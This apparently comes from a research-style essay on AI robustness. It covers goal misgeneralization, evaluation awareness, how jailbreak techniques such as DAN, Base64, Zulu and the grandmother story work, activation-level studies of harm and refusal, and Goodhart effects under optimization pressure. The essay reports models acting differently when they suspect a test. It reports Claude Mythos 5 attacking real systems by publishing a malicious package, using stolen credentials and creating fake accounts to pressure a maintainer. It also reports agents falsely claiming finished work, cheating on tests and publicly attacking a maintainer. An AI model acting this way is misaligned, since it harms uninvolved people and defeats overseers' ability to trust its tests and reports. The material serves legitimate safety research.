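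Large effective robustness is rare, but CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, has it. In 2021 Alec Radford and others at OpenAI compared CLIP with a standard classifier that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2%. On photographs of household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places, CLIP scored 72.3% and the standard classifier 32.6%. Alex Fang and others (2022) traced the advantage mainly to the variety of CLIP's training images. Some of what was new to the standard classifier was probably fairly familiar to CLIP, so any figure for robustness to a shift depends on the training distribution as well as on the test.

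The same relationship appears in language tasks. Anas Awadalla and others (2022) tested over 350 question-answering models and found that in many cases accuracy on familiar data alone determined accuracy on new data. This is reassuring for anyone who can test only on familiar data. However, Olawale Salaudeen and others (2025) argue that a benchmark where this relationship holds is a poor test of whether models rely on misleading patterns. If a shift reversed such a pattern, the models that had exploited it best would score high on the old data and low on the new. A well-known set of experiments with game-playing agents deliberately created such shifts.

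### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

Lauro Langosco and others (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained reinforcement learning agents in simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and getting to the end required the same moves. The experimenters then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over the obstacles and ran to the far right, often passing the coin on the way. They had kept their skill at the game but used it to pursue something other than the coin.

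The same paper describes three similar experiments.

| Task | What went together in training | What the test separated | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | The cheese and the top right corner | The cheese lay anywhere in the maze | Went to the corner |
| Reach a yellow line in a maze | Yellow colour and the shape of a line | The maze held a yellow gem and a red line | Mostly went to the yellow gem |
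| Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collecting every key and opening as many chests as possible, because keys were scarce | Keys outnumbered chests | Kept collecting keys it could not use |

In the gem experiment neither choice is clearly wrong, since training never settled whether colour or shape mattered. The other tasks have the same gap in a less obvious form. CoinRun's reward rule would have scored every possible level correctly, but on the levels used in training, an agent that sought the coin and one that sought the right-hand end earned identical rewards. The network then learns whichever goal is easier to learn. The failure became much rarer when the experimenters placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, which is an easy fix for designers who know which correlation to break.

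Some researchers expect the same split on a much larger scale if capabilities rise quickly, a scenario they call the sharp left turn.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish this failure from a loss of competence. Two agents could each miss the coin in 60% of the altered levels, one because it keeps falling into pits and the other because it clears every pit but runs past the coin. They are equally fragile by the shift formula. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to record what each agent achieves when it misses the coin, or move the coin and the end of the level separately and see which one the agent follows.

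An agent's score is sometimes evidence of whether it has lost its competence or is competently doing the wrong thing. Rohin Shah and others (2022) described an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and kept losing points. An agent that had lost its competence would have wandered about and should have scored near zero.

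Shah and others also found a case in a language model, DeepMind's Gopher. Their prompt contained sample dialogues in which the model was given a sum with two unknowns, asked the user for their values, and then worked it out. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often asked a needless question, for instance what 6 was, before giving the right answer. Every sample dialogue had included a question to the user, and the model continued that pattern.

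Recent language models provide cases that are more serious and harder to interpret. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

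The direct question tests competence separately. The model passed, so ignorance of the harm can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't quite show that the model has a wrong goal, because in the middle of a long task a model may fail to use knowledge that it readily produces when asked. But that explanation is much narrower than "the situation was unfamiliar", and experimenters could check it by asking the model the question at the moment of decision.

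### A shift the model can notice

Unlike the CoinRun agents, which presumably had no notion of being tested, many current language models do have one, and this makes the move from testing to deployment an unusual kind of shift. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses *evaluation invariance* for the property one would want alongside it, which is that the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test.

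This problem has the same structure as the coin and the end of the level. Developers can only reward or penalise behaviour they observe. If the situations they observe tend to look like tests, a model that always behaves well scores the same as one that behaves well only when it seems to be in a test. Moving the coin was easy, but here developers would have to build tests that the model can't recognise, which is becoming difficult.

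AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

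Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour, and the model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of them. If the runs are a fair sample of use, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model may act differently when it doesn't think of a test, only 40 of the runs are evidence about that case, and 40 clean runs support only the claim that the rate is below about 7%. Those 40 may also be unrepresentative, since something about them kept the model from thinking of a test. To claim the 0.3% bound for that case too, the developer needs evaluation invariance as a bridge premise.

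The figure alone doesn't show whether that premise is false. A model can consider whether it is in a test and decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave as before. Finding out whether the belief affects behaviour takes an experiment, and several experiments indicate that it can. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes one in which researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a coding environment that tempts models to cheat, and added one line to the prompt telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was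 a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

According to cheema, Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, on transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Counting only the cases in which a model mentions a test would miss some, because models do not always put this awareness into words, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

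When a model notices that it is being tested, the test can make its behavior look worse than it is in real use, as well as better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions.

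This seems to conflict with peralice's result, where one line about a benchmark made a large difference. But the two results may be compatible, because that line also hinted that the benchmark measured behaviour. If so, whether a model suspects a test matters less than what it thinks the test rewards. A test score could then be too high or too low to predict behaviour in use, and a developer couldn't safely treat it as an upper or lower bound.

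Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model believes that nothing is real. The July incident is a good reason to agree. Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones, so it may also do to real people anything it is willing to do in what it believes is a simulation. Good behaviour is much less informative when the model has recognised the test.

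Developers can try to make the shift smaller. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, simulates a new model's deployment using real conversations with users of an earlier model, with identifying details removed. Such tests should contain fewer signs that they are artificial, and they cover what users actually ask for. But they contain only the opportunities for harm that those users happened to provide. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* objects more generally that checking any measure of how real a test looks to a model requires deployment data, so the measure itself depends on generalising from tests to use. Companies can safely wait for such data only in low-stakes settings.

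### Links to adversarial robustness

If robustness to shift and robustness to adversarial inputs went together, developers could test for one and infer the other. For one special kind of shift, random noise, there is a proof. Suppose someone adds independent random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value of an image, and a classifier then errs with probability *μ*, which is below one half. Nic Ford and others (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used a theorem about the normal distribution to show that at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance

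$$d=\sigma\,z_\mu$$

of an image that the classifier gets wrong. Here *z*_*μ* is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability *μ*, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

For an error rate of 1%, *z*_*μ* is about 2.3. In an image with 150,000 pixel values, the noise has a typical length of *σ* times the square root of 150,000, or about 387*σ*. So a change of about 2.3*σ*, more than 160 times smaller than the noise, is enough to reach an error if it points in the right direction. To keep errors at least 10*σ* away from most noisy images, the classifier would have to fail on fewer than one noisy image in 10²³. We should therefore expect adversarial examples from any classifier with an ordinary error rate in noise, and they need no special explanation.

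The proof also works in reverse. If most noisy images have no error nearby, errors on noisy images must be very rare. But the proof covers only this kind of noise and this measure of distance, and most real shifts look nothing like random noise.

A looser argument that covers more cases is that an adversarial input is the worst case of a distribution shift. Image classifiers pick up superficial patterns that happen to predict the label in their training data. Dong Yin and others (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, filtered images until people saw only plain grey, and a classifier trained on such images still got about half of ImageNet right. These patterns can be disrupted by accident in a shift or on purpose by an attacker. As long as a model makes errors under ordinary shifts, there will be errors for an attacker to find.

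The shared cause does not guarantee that one remedy will fix both problems. *Adversarial training*, the usual defence against attacks, trains a model on inputs that an attack program has altered. Yin and others found that it helped against fine-grained changes to images but hurt against broad, smooth ones such as fog, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. The training seems to have replaced one set of superficial patterns with another. Mazda Moayeri and others (2022) showed mathematically how this can happen in a simple linear model. Adversarial training can make the model rely more on misleading features, which lowers its accuracy when a shift changes those features.

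In the broadest measurement, Taori and others evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used artificial changes, such as blur, noise and small adversarial perturbations, and others used natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs. Robustness to the artificial changes was at best weakly predictive of effective robustness to the natural ones. Most techniques designed to increase robustness gave no effective robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it still left most of the accuracy gap.

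In *OODRobustBench*, Lin Li and others (2024) attacked 706 models built to resist attack, using shifted images. Resistance fell sharply under the shift, but the models that resisted best on familiar images generally also resisted best on the new ones. A ranking of models by adversarial robustness on familiar data should therefore roughly hold on new data. This is another case of accuracy on the line, with accuracy under attack on both axes. It doesn't justify inferring performance on shifted images that haven't been attacked from performance under attack.

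For images, fragility to adversarial changes and fragility to distribution shift have a common source, and for noise the connection between them is provable. How much robustness to one improves robustness to the other depends on how much the two sets of changes overlap. Small adversarial changes and natural shifts appear to overlap only slightly.

The evidence for language models is much thinner. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on two collections of adversarially altered texts and two of supposedly unfamiliar ones, product reviews and medical cases. It tested each model alone and with two techniques for cleaning up the input, one designed against attacks and the other against shifts. Across these versions of each model, the relation between performance on the altered texts and performance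 on the unfamiliar ones was neutral for Llama2-7b, negative for Llama2-13b and positive for Mixtral-8x7b.

Much of the negative result comes from one technique on one benchmark. The defence against attacks lowered Llama2-13b's accuracy on altered prompts from 77.4% to 58.3%, while raising its accuracy on product reviews from 75.7% to 80.5%. The same defence raised both of Mixtral's scores. Yang and colleagues had only three or four scores per model on each benchmark, and they rescaled these to run from 0 to 1 before fitting a line, so a difference of one percentage point could count as much as a difference of twenty. They describe their conclusion as "not definite" and suspect that the product reviews were more familiar to Mixtral than to the other two models.

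These correlations also bear on a narrower question than the one Taori and others studied. They compare versions of one model with different cleaning techniques, so they show whether a particular defence carries over, not whether models that resist attacks tend to cope well with new situations. *Robustness in Large Language Models* names reliance on misleading correlations as a cause of both kinds of failure and suggests that a weakness of one kind may make the other more likely. The results on images make this plausible, but it is a hypothesis about mechanism. To test it, researchers would need what Taori and others had for images: a few hundred models, many kinds of shift, and attacks aimed at each model in turn.

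## Whether jailbreaks show that a model has the wrong goals

Some writers take jailbreaks, the best-known failures of chat models, as evidence about the models' goals. Jérémy Andréoletti does so in *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a February 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate the risks of AI. Andréoletti uses *inner misalignment* to mean that a model trained to behave well may pursue a different objective internally, one that departs from the intended behaviour when conditions shift. *Alignment by default* is the more hopeful view that capable models learn human values fairly easily, because those values appear throughout the training data. The post associates this view with Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Jan Leike.

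### From failed refusals to a wrong goal

Andréoletti considers only indisputably harmful requests, such as those for a nerve agent recipe or for help hacking a hospital.

1. The rule "don't help people do serious, foreseeable harm" is simple, and the training data contain it in abundance.
2. Developers reward the right behaviour. Nobody marks a recipe for sarin as a good answer, so the training signal isn't at fault.
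3. AI companies have strong commercial, regulatory and reputational reasons to make the rule hold, and they have worked on it for years.
4. If alignment by default works for any value, it should work for this one.
5. Cheap tricks still defeat the rule. People have put the request into Zulu or the past tense, encoded it, hidden it in a data file, or shown the model hundreds of invented examples of compliance.
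6. Anyone who understood the rule and cared about it would see through these tricks. The model has therefore learned narrow substitutes, which produce refusals only on requests like those in training.
7. This is goal misgeneralization, and so inner misalignment.
8. Current models thus fail to converge on even a simple human value, which is evidence against alignment by default.

The meaning of robustness changes between steps 5 and 7, because the selection rule and the property are both different. Step 5 is about a model failing to refuse on inputs that attackers searched for, while step 7 is about a model no longer having the intended goal when conditions shift in the ordinary course of events.

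The change of selection rule is less serious for prompts that people might write without trying to trick the model. A Zulu speaker might ask for a nerve agent in Zulu, and a programmer might paste a request into a data file out of habit. Developers can measure refusals on such requests directly, and if the model often fails to refuse, it has failed under ordinary distribution shift. The same is not true of prompts that somebody tuned over many attempts. One commenter on the post observed that a carefully tuned jailbreak usually becomes much less effective when somebody paraphrases it.

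The change of property is harder to justify. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had an identifiable goal, which was to reach the right-hand end of the level. A model that answers a harmful request in Zulu has stopped refusing, but it is usually just doing what the user asked, which its training also rewarded. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) uses two explanations of jailbreaks proposed by Alexander Wei and others, and neither involves a hidden goal. The first is *competing objectives*, in which the habit of following instructions conflicts with the habit of refusing, as when a prompt asks how to build a bomb and tells the model to begin with "Sure, here's". The second is *mismatched generalization*. Safety training uses much less varied text than the general training before it, so a model may be able to read a format in which it never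 learned to refuse.

The argument therefore needs a bridge premise, that refusals fail because the model has a different aim. Most of the replies offer other causes.

### Deception, personas and misuse

An agent can be tricked into doing harm without having bad values. One commenter cites the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a child destroys a planet in what he believes is a simulation. In one well-known jailbreak, the user says that their late grandmother used to sing a napalm recipe as a lullaby, and asks the model to repeat it. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, and repeating it would do no further harm. Another participant therefore argues that the model is gullible but makes a reasonable moral decision given what it believes. Such stories also work only on a model that gives weight to moral reasons, so their success is some evidence that the model has absorbed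 a moral outlook.

This explains sob stories well, but a request in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, gives the model no false reason to comply. Collections of jailbreaks that people have used in practice could probably show how many depend on false stories, but nobody in the discussion had counted them.

Another reply is that a language model can write as many different characters, or *personas*, and training makes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant the default. On this view, the "DAN" prompts, which tell the model to play an AI that can "do anything now", replace the assistant with another character but leave the assistant's values unchanged. One commenter compares asking whether a language model is aligned to asking whether the human race is left-handed. Hundreds of invented examples, or slow escalation over a long conversation, would work by letting the character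 drift.

A response in the thread accepts most of this but points out that people have to deal with the whole system. Alignment by default would then require both that developers can easily train a good persona and that this persona stays in charge under realistic attack. Jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second condition but weaker evidence against the first, because some jailbreaks don't seem to involve a change of character.

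The persona view also predicts that a model that has taken on a bad character will behave badly in ways beyond answering the one harmful request. Standard jailbreak tests can't check this because they consist of harmful requests, as *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"* notes. To test the prediction, researchers would have to jailbreak a model and then give it unrelated work in the same conversation.

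A third commenter thinks jailbreaks show only that alignment is imperfect, which leaves open how perfect it needs to be. A rule that fails in Zulu has a gap, which is different from the model having a rival goal. This objection weakens step 7 much more than step 8, because people who expected models to learn the rule easily should still be surprised by large gaps.

Other people class jailbreaks as misuse, because a human has to carry out the jailbreak and the model then serves that human's aim. They seem right that the bad aim belongs to the attacker. But the developers intended the model to refuse such people, so the misuse succeeds only because the model's trained disposition to refuse failed.

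Andréoletti argues in a footnote that jailbreaks are not merely a lack of adversarial robustness, because models seem to know the rule they are breaking even while jailbroken, and a system that was simply confused would not. Whether jailbroken models do know the rule depends on what happens inside them.

### Whether the model knows

Researchers look for such knowledge in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes text. A common method compares average activations for two sets of prompts:

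$$v=\frac{1}{|D_{+}|}\sum_{x\in D_{+}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{-}|}\sum_{x\in D_{-}}h(x).$$

Here *D*₊ might be a set of harmful prompts and *D*₋ a set of harmless ones, and *h(x)* is the list of activations at a chosen point in the model for the prompt *x*. The vector *v* is a direction, and the more a new prompt's activations point along it, the stronger the "harmful" signal. Researchers can also add *v* to the model's activations, which is called *steering*, to see whether its behaviour changes.

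Jain and colleagues found evidence against Andréoletti's claim. They trained small models on an artificial language whose instructions combine a task with an object, as "design a bike" and "design a bomb" do, so they knew exactly which combinations were unsafe. Safety training changed the weights only slightly, in a way that cancelled the signal from unsafe inputs and made safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters. Jailbreak inputs produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so their signal was not cancelled. Jain and colleagues also ran similar experiments on Llama models where possible. If jailbreaks generally work this way, the model breaks the rule because it fails to detect that the rule applies.

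However, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, that models represent harm separately from refusal. Chat software adds a few formatting symbols after the user's text, and when the researchers removed these symbols, models refused harmful requests much less often. At the last piece of the user's text, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model complied, while at the last formatting symbol they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

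To check that a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, Zhao and colleagues gave it harmless instructions and asked whether each could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same steering makes a model refuse ordinary requests. Steering can apparently make a model refuse something it still classes as harmless.

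Jailbreaks often do the opposite. They lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some. A detector that used only the harmfulness signal caught 75% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, whereas Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to spot unsafe text, caught 17.8%. Andréoletti's description fits those cases fairly well. That description may also be compatible with Jain and colleagues' result, because the clusters they found came from safety training and might reflect refusal more than harm.

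*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of attack and also examines what happens while the model writes its answer. Llama-3.1-8B showed the following pattern, and Qwen-2.5-7B was similar.

| Attack | Harm signal after the prompt | Refusal signal after the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns a persona | High | Low | High |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Low | High | High |
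| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Low | Low | Moderate |

Whether the model "knows" a request is harmful depends on the attack and on the moment. With DAN, it detects the harm from the start, as both Andréoletti and the persona view would predict. With CodeAttack, it represents the prompt as almost harmless, as in Jain and colleagues' account, and detects some of the harm only after it starts answering. This may be because harmful text is easier to recognise when it is no longer disguised. The PAIR result is puzzling because the refusal signal was high and the model still complied, so that signal can't be the only thing that determines whether a model refuses.

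Researchers may also be able to detect information in a model that the model itself does not use. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports that, on data that included attacks, simple classifiers could tell harmful from harmless inputs with 76% to 93% accuracy, depending on the model layer. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) likewise finds a clear separation between jailbreaks and benign prompts, but cautions that this does not show that a layer causes the behaviour. A classifier might also pick up the unusual style of a jailbreak instead of its harmful content.

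Even a model that detects harm may comply without having harm as a goal. Chua and colleagues think that the refusal signal often comes too late to redirect an answer that has already started, much as a person may realise halfway through a sentence that they are giving away a secret and still finish it. They fine-tuned the models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, both on the prompt and during the answer. The average success rate of four attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 for Llama and 4.75 for Qwen. The success of such a narrow change suggests a weak link between recognising harm and acting on that recognition, more than it suggests a rival goal. But the fine-tuning also included ordinary practice in refusing, which may account for some of the improvement.

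The evidence therefore supports step 6 better than step 7. In at least some jailbreaks, a model recognises that a request is harmful but complies anyway. This counts against alignment by default, which requires models to act on human values, not just recognise them, but it doesn't show that the model is pursuing a different goal.

### Misconduct without an attacker

Other observations would be more informative.

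| What to look at | A model that someone has tricked | A model with a different aim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to mislead it | Behaves well | Still misbehaves |
| Somebody corrects its false belief | Stops | Carries on, or finds a new excuse |
| What the misconduct achieves | What the attacker asked for | Something nobody asked for |

Some invented figures show why the first row matters most. Suppose people can jailbreak 98% of models with good aims and 99% of models with bad aims. Finding a jailbreak then barely changes the odds that a model has bad aims, multiplying them by 99/98, or about 1.01. Now suppose that, with no attacker present, 5% of models with good aims and 50% of those with bad aims do serious harm in some test. Seeing such harm multiplies the odds by 10. Andréoletti sensibly emphasizes tricks that take little effort, since good aims should protect a model against those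 more often, which makes a successful one better evidence of bad aims.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes a case partway between the two. After further training only on mathematics or code, reasoning models began to reason their way into fulfilling harmful requests, for example by assuming that the user had innocent intentions. The request is still harmful, but the model supplies the false story itself.

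The most serious recent cases come from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Each model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. Nobody was attacking the models, but the prompts had unintentionally misinformed them. The reply about deceived agents might therefore still apply, and the second row of the table becomes the important one.

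Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have made an honest but careless mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name was similar to the fictional company's. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Claude Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the transcript from various points with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to write that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence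 was unambiguous. When fresh copies of the model were shown the same outputs without the history, they were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The belief in a simulation therefore seems to have been partly an excuse.

In a similar incident at UK AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the situation with other companies' models and found similar behaviour, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

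These cases are much better evidence than jailbreaks that a model has the wrong aims. However, Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had any goal beyond completing the task, or that they tried to hide what they did. It attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning. If a model's aims include how much weight it gives to other people's safety, then Mythos 5 had the wrong aims. But unlike the CoinRun agents, it was not, as far as anyone can tell, pursuing a goal of its own. Its instructions in the tests were also to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. These findings are Anthropic's assessment of its own product, though METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

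Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) gives a less dramatic example from ordinary work. It describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often stopped early, reported that they had finished, and played down what they had left out. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. The models seem to have known the rule and broken it without a jailbreak, which is the kind of case Andréoletti's footnote needed. Even so, the researcher doubts that they have coherent misaligned goals, and suggests that training on work that is hard to check rewarded a mixture of habits that make results look successful. The post covers one person's unusually demanding use of models that newer ones have since replaced.

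Cheating is also common in tests. In an analysis published in July 2026, UK AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat on some runs of its cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic cites an incident outside any test. A maintainer of a widely used software library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. As far as we know from Anthropic's account, nobody had tricked the agent with a clever prompt. But we can't tell whether it had a wrong aim or a badly worded instruction without knowing what its owner had told it to do.

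### Good aims and resistance to jailbreaks

The opposite mistake is to infer good aims from resistance to jailbreaks. On the invented figures above, resistance would double the odds of good aims, because 2% of models with good aims resist jailbreaks and only 1% of models with bad aims do. But this assumes that resistance is related to aims, and it may not be. A model with quite different aims could still refuse to discuss nerve agents, either because refusing doesn't interfere with those aims or because it is trying to pass its tests.

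The resistance often comes from outside the model. Companies protect their best-defended systems with *classifiers*, separate programs that block dangerous requests and outputs. According to Anthropic, the cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. That would have made the systems safer without changing the recklessness and biased reasoning of the models inside them.

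Fable 5 was one of the two models that held out best in FAR.AI's tests. Yet Anthropic reports that in a business simulation it rationalised taking part in price-fixing, a practice it had earlier described as unethical.

Andréoletti also concedes, in another footnote, that solving jailbreaks would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because succeeding after many years of trial and error differs from getting it right at the start. Developers would get better evidence about a model's aims by switching off the classifiers and giving the model long tasks in which nobody is trying to trick it and causing harm would help it finish. They would still have to keep it from recognising the test.

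## Robustness to optimization pressure

A developer applies optimization pressure when they have a model draft 1,000 answers and keep the one a grader scores highest. The model and the questions are the same as for a single draft, and nobody is looking for failures. But the selection favours high scores whatever their cause, including mistakes by the grader.

Let *U(n)* be the average proxy score of the top-scoring candidate among *n*, and *V(n)* its average true value. Someone who calls a proxy robust to pressure may mean that its scores stay accurate:

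$$U(n)-V(n)\;\le\;\tau\quad\text{for every } n \text{ up to some limit.}$$

Or they may mean only that stricter selection never does much harm, so that the true value never falls far below its earlier peak:

$$\max_{m\le n}V(m)-V(n)\;\le\;\tau .$$

These claims can come apart, because selection may keep improving the outcome even while the scores become very inaccurate.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarize. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height, which can be extended to illustrate all four.

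- **Regressional.** Height and skill are imperfectly correlated. The tallest applicants play better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests.
- **Extremal.** At extreme values the relation itself changes. The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal.** Raising the proxy need not raise the goal. Thick soles make a player measure taller without improving their game.
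- **Adversarial.** Applicants learn the rule and lie about their height.

Only the adversarial kind requires an opponent with its own aims. The others can occur when a search with no aims picks the highest-scoring option, though some writers argue that a strong enough optimizer is itself an adversary.

### Normal errors

In the simplest model, the proxy score is the true value plus an error. Suppose both are independent and normally distributed across candidates, with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2. The highest of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6.

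The value and the error have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3, and its proxy score is too high by the same amount. Both the true value and the overestimate keep growing with more candidates. A perfect grader would have found a candidate worth 3.2, and a random choice would have been worth 0.

If the error has variance *σ*² instead of 1, the true value makes up a share 1/(1 + *σ*²) of the score. When the errors are three times as spread out as the true values, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has a score of about 10.2 and a true value of about 1.0. Selecting with such a poor measurement is still better than not selecting at all.

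*Embedded Agency* says that regressional Goodhart appears to be the easiest kind to beat, by applying Bayes' rule. In the equal-variance case, this means halving every score. The scores are then accurate on average, but the same candidate wins because the order doesn't change. The correction changes the choice only if the grader is less reliable for some candidates than for others.

### Rare, enormous errors

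Now suppose the grader is perfect except on one candidate in 10,000, to which it adds a random bonus in the thousands. If the pool contains any such candidates, the one with the largest bonus wins whatever its true value, which is 0 on average. The table compares this grader with the one that makes normal errors.

| Candidates | Proxy score, normal error | True value, normal error | True value, rare malfunctions |
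|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

A developer who tested the malfunctioning grader on up to 1,000 candidates would think it was the better of the two. But with 100,000 candidates, it does no better than picking at random.

The malfunctions crudely approximate a *heavy-tailed* error, one for which the probability of an error larger than *t* falls more slowly than any exponential in *t*. With such an error, an extremely high score most likely comes from an extremely large error and an ordinary true value. In this model, the true value returns to its average only if the error is independent of it and has the heavier tail, and there are enough candidates to reach that tail. If the true value has the heavier tail, it mostly determines the top scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value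 alignment* (2024) studies the same model and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect for normal errors. For power-law errors with a heavier tail than the true value, it finds a negative correlation between score and true value among the top scores.

Developers often limit pressure by penalizing a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. They usually measure the distance by the *KL divergence*

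$$K=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where *π*₀(*y*) and *π*(*y*) are the probabilities of the output *y* before and after the change. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

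Suppose, for example, that the original model gives outputs with a reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*². A new version behaves as before 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise gives an output with a reward above a million. Such outputs used to have a probability of 10⁻¹², so they are now a billion times as common. The logarithm of a billion is about 21, so *K* is only about 21/1,000, or 0.02, yet the average reward is at least about 1,000. If rewards were normal with variance 1, giving outputs with a reward above a million once in 1,000 times would make *K* about 500 million, so the penalty would prevent it.

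Kwa and colleagues showed that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value. The reward models they tested had errors consistent with light tails. They warned that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

That finding makes it harder to explain why true reward falls in experiments. If the tails are light, the independence assumption is probably wrong. A grader that favors confident, tidy answers may overrate wrong answers in particular, and stricter selection can then lower true value even without enormous errors.

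### The rise and fall of true reward

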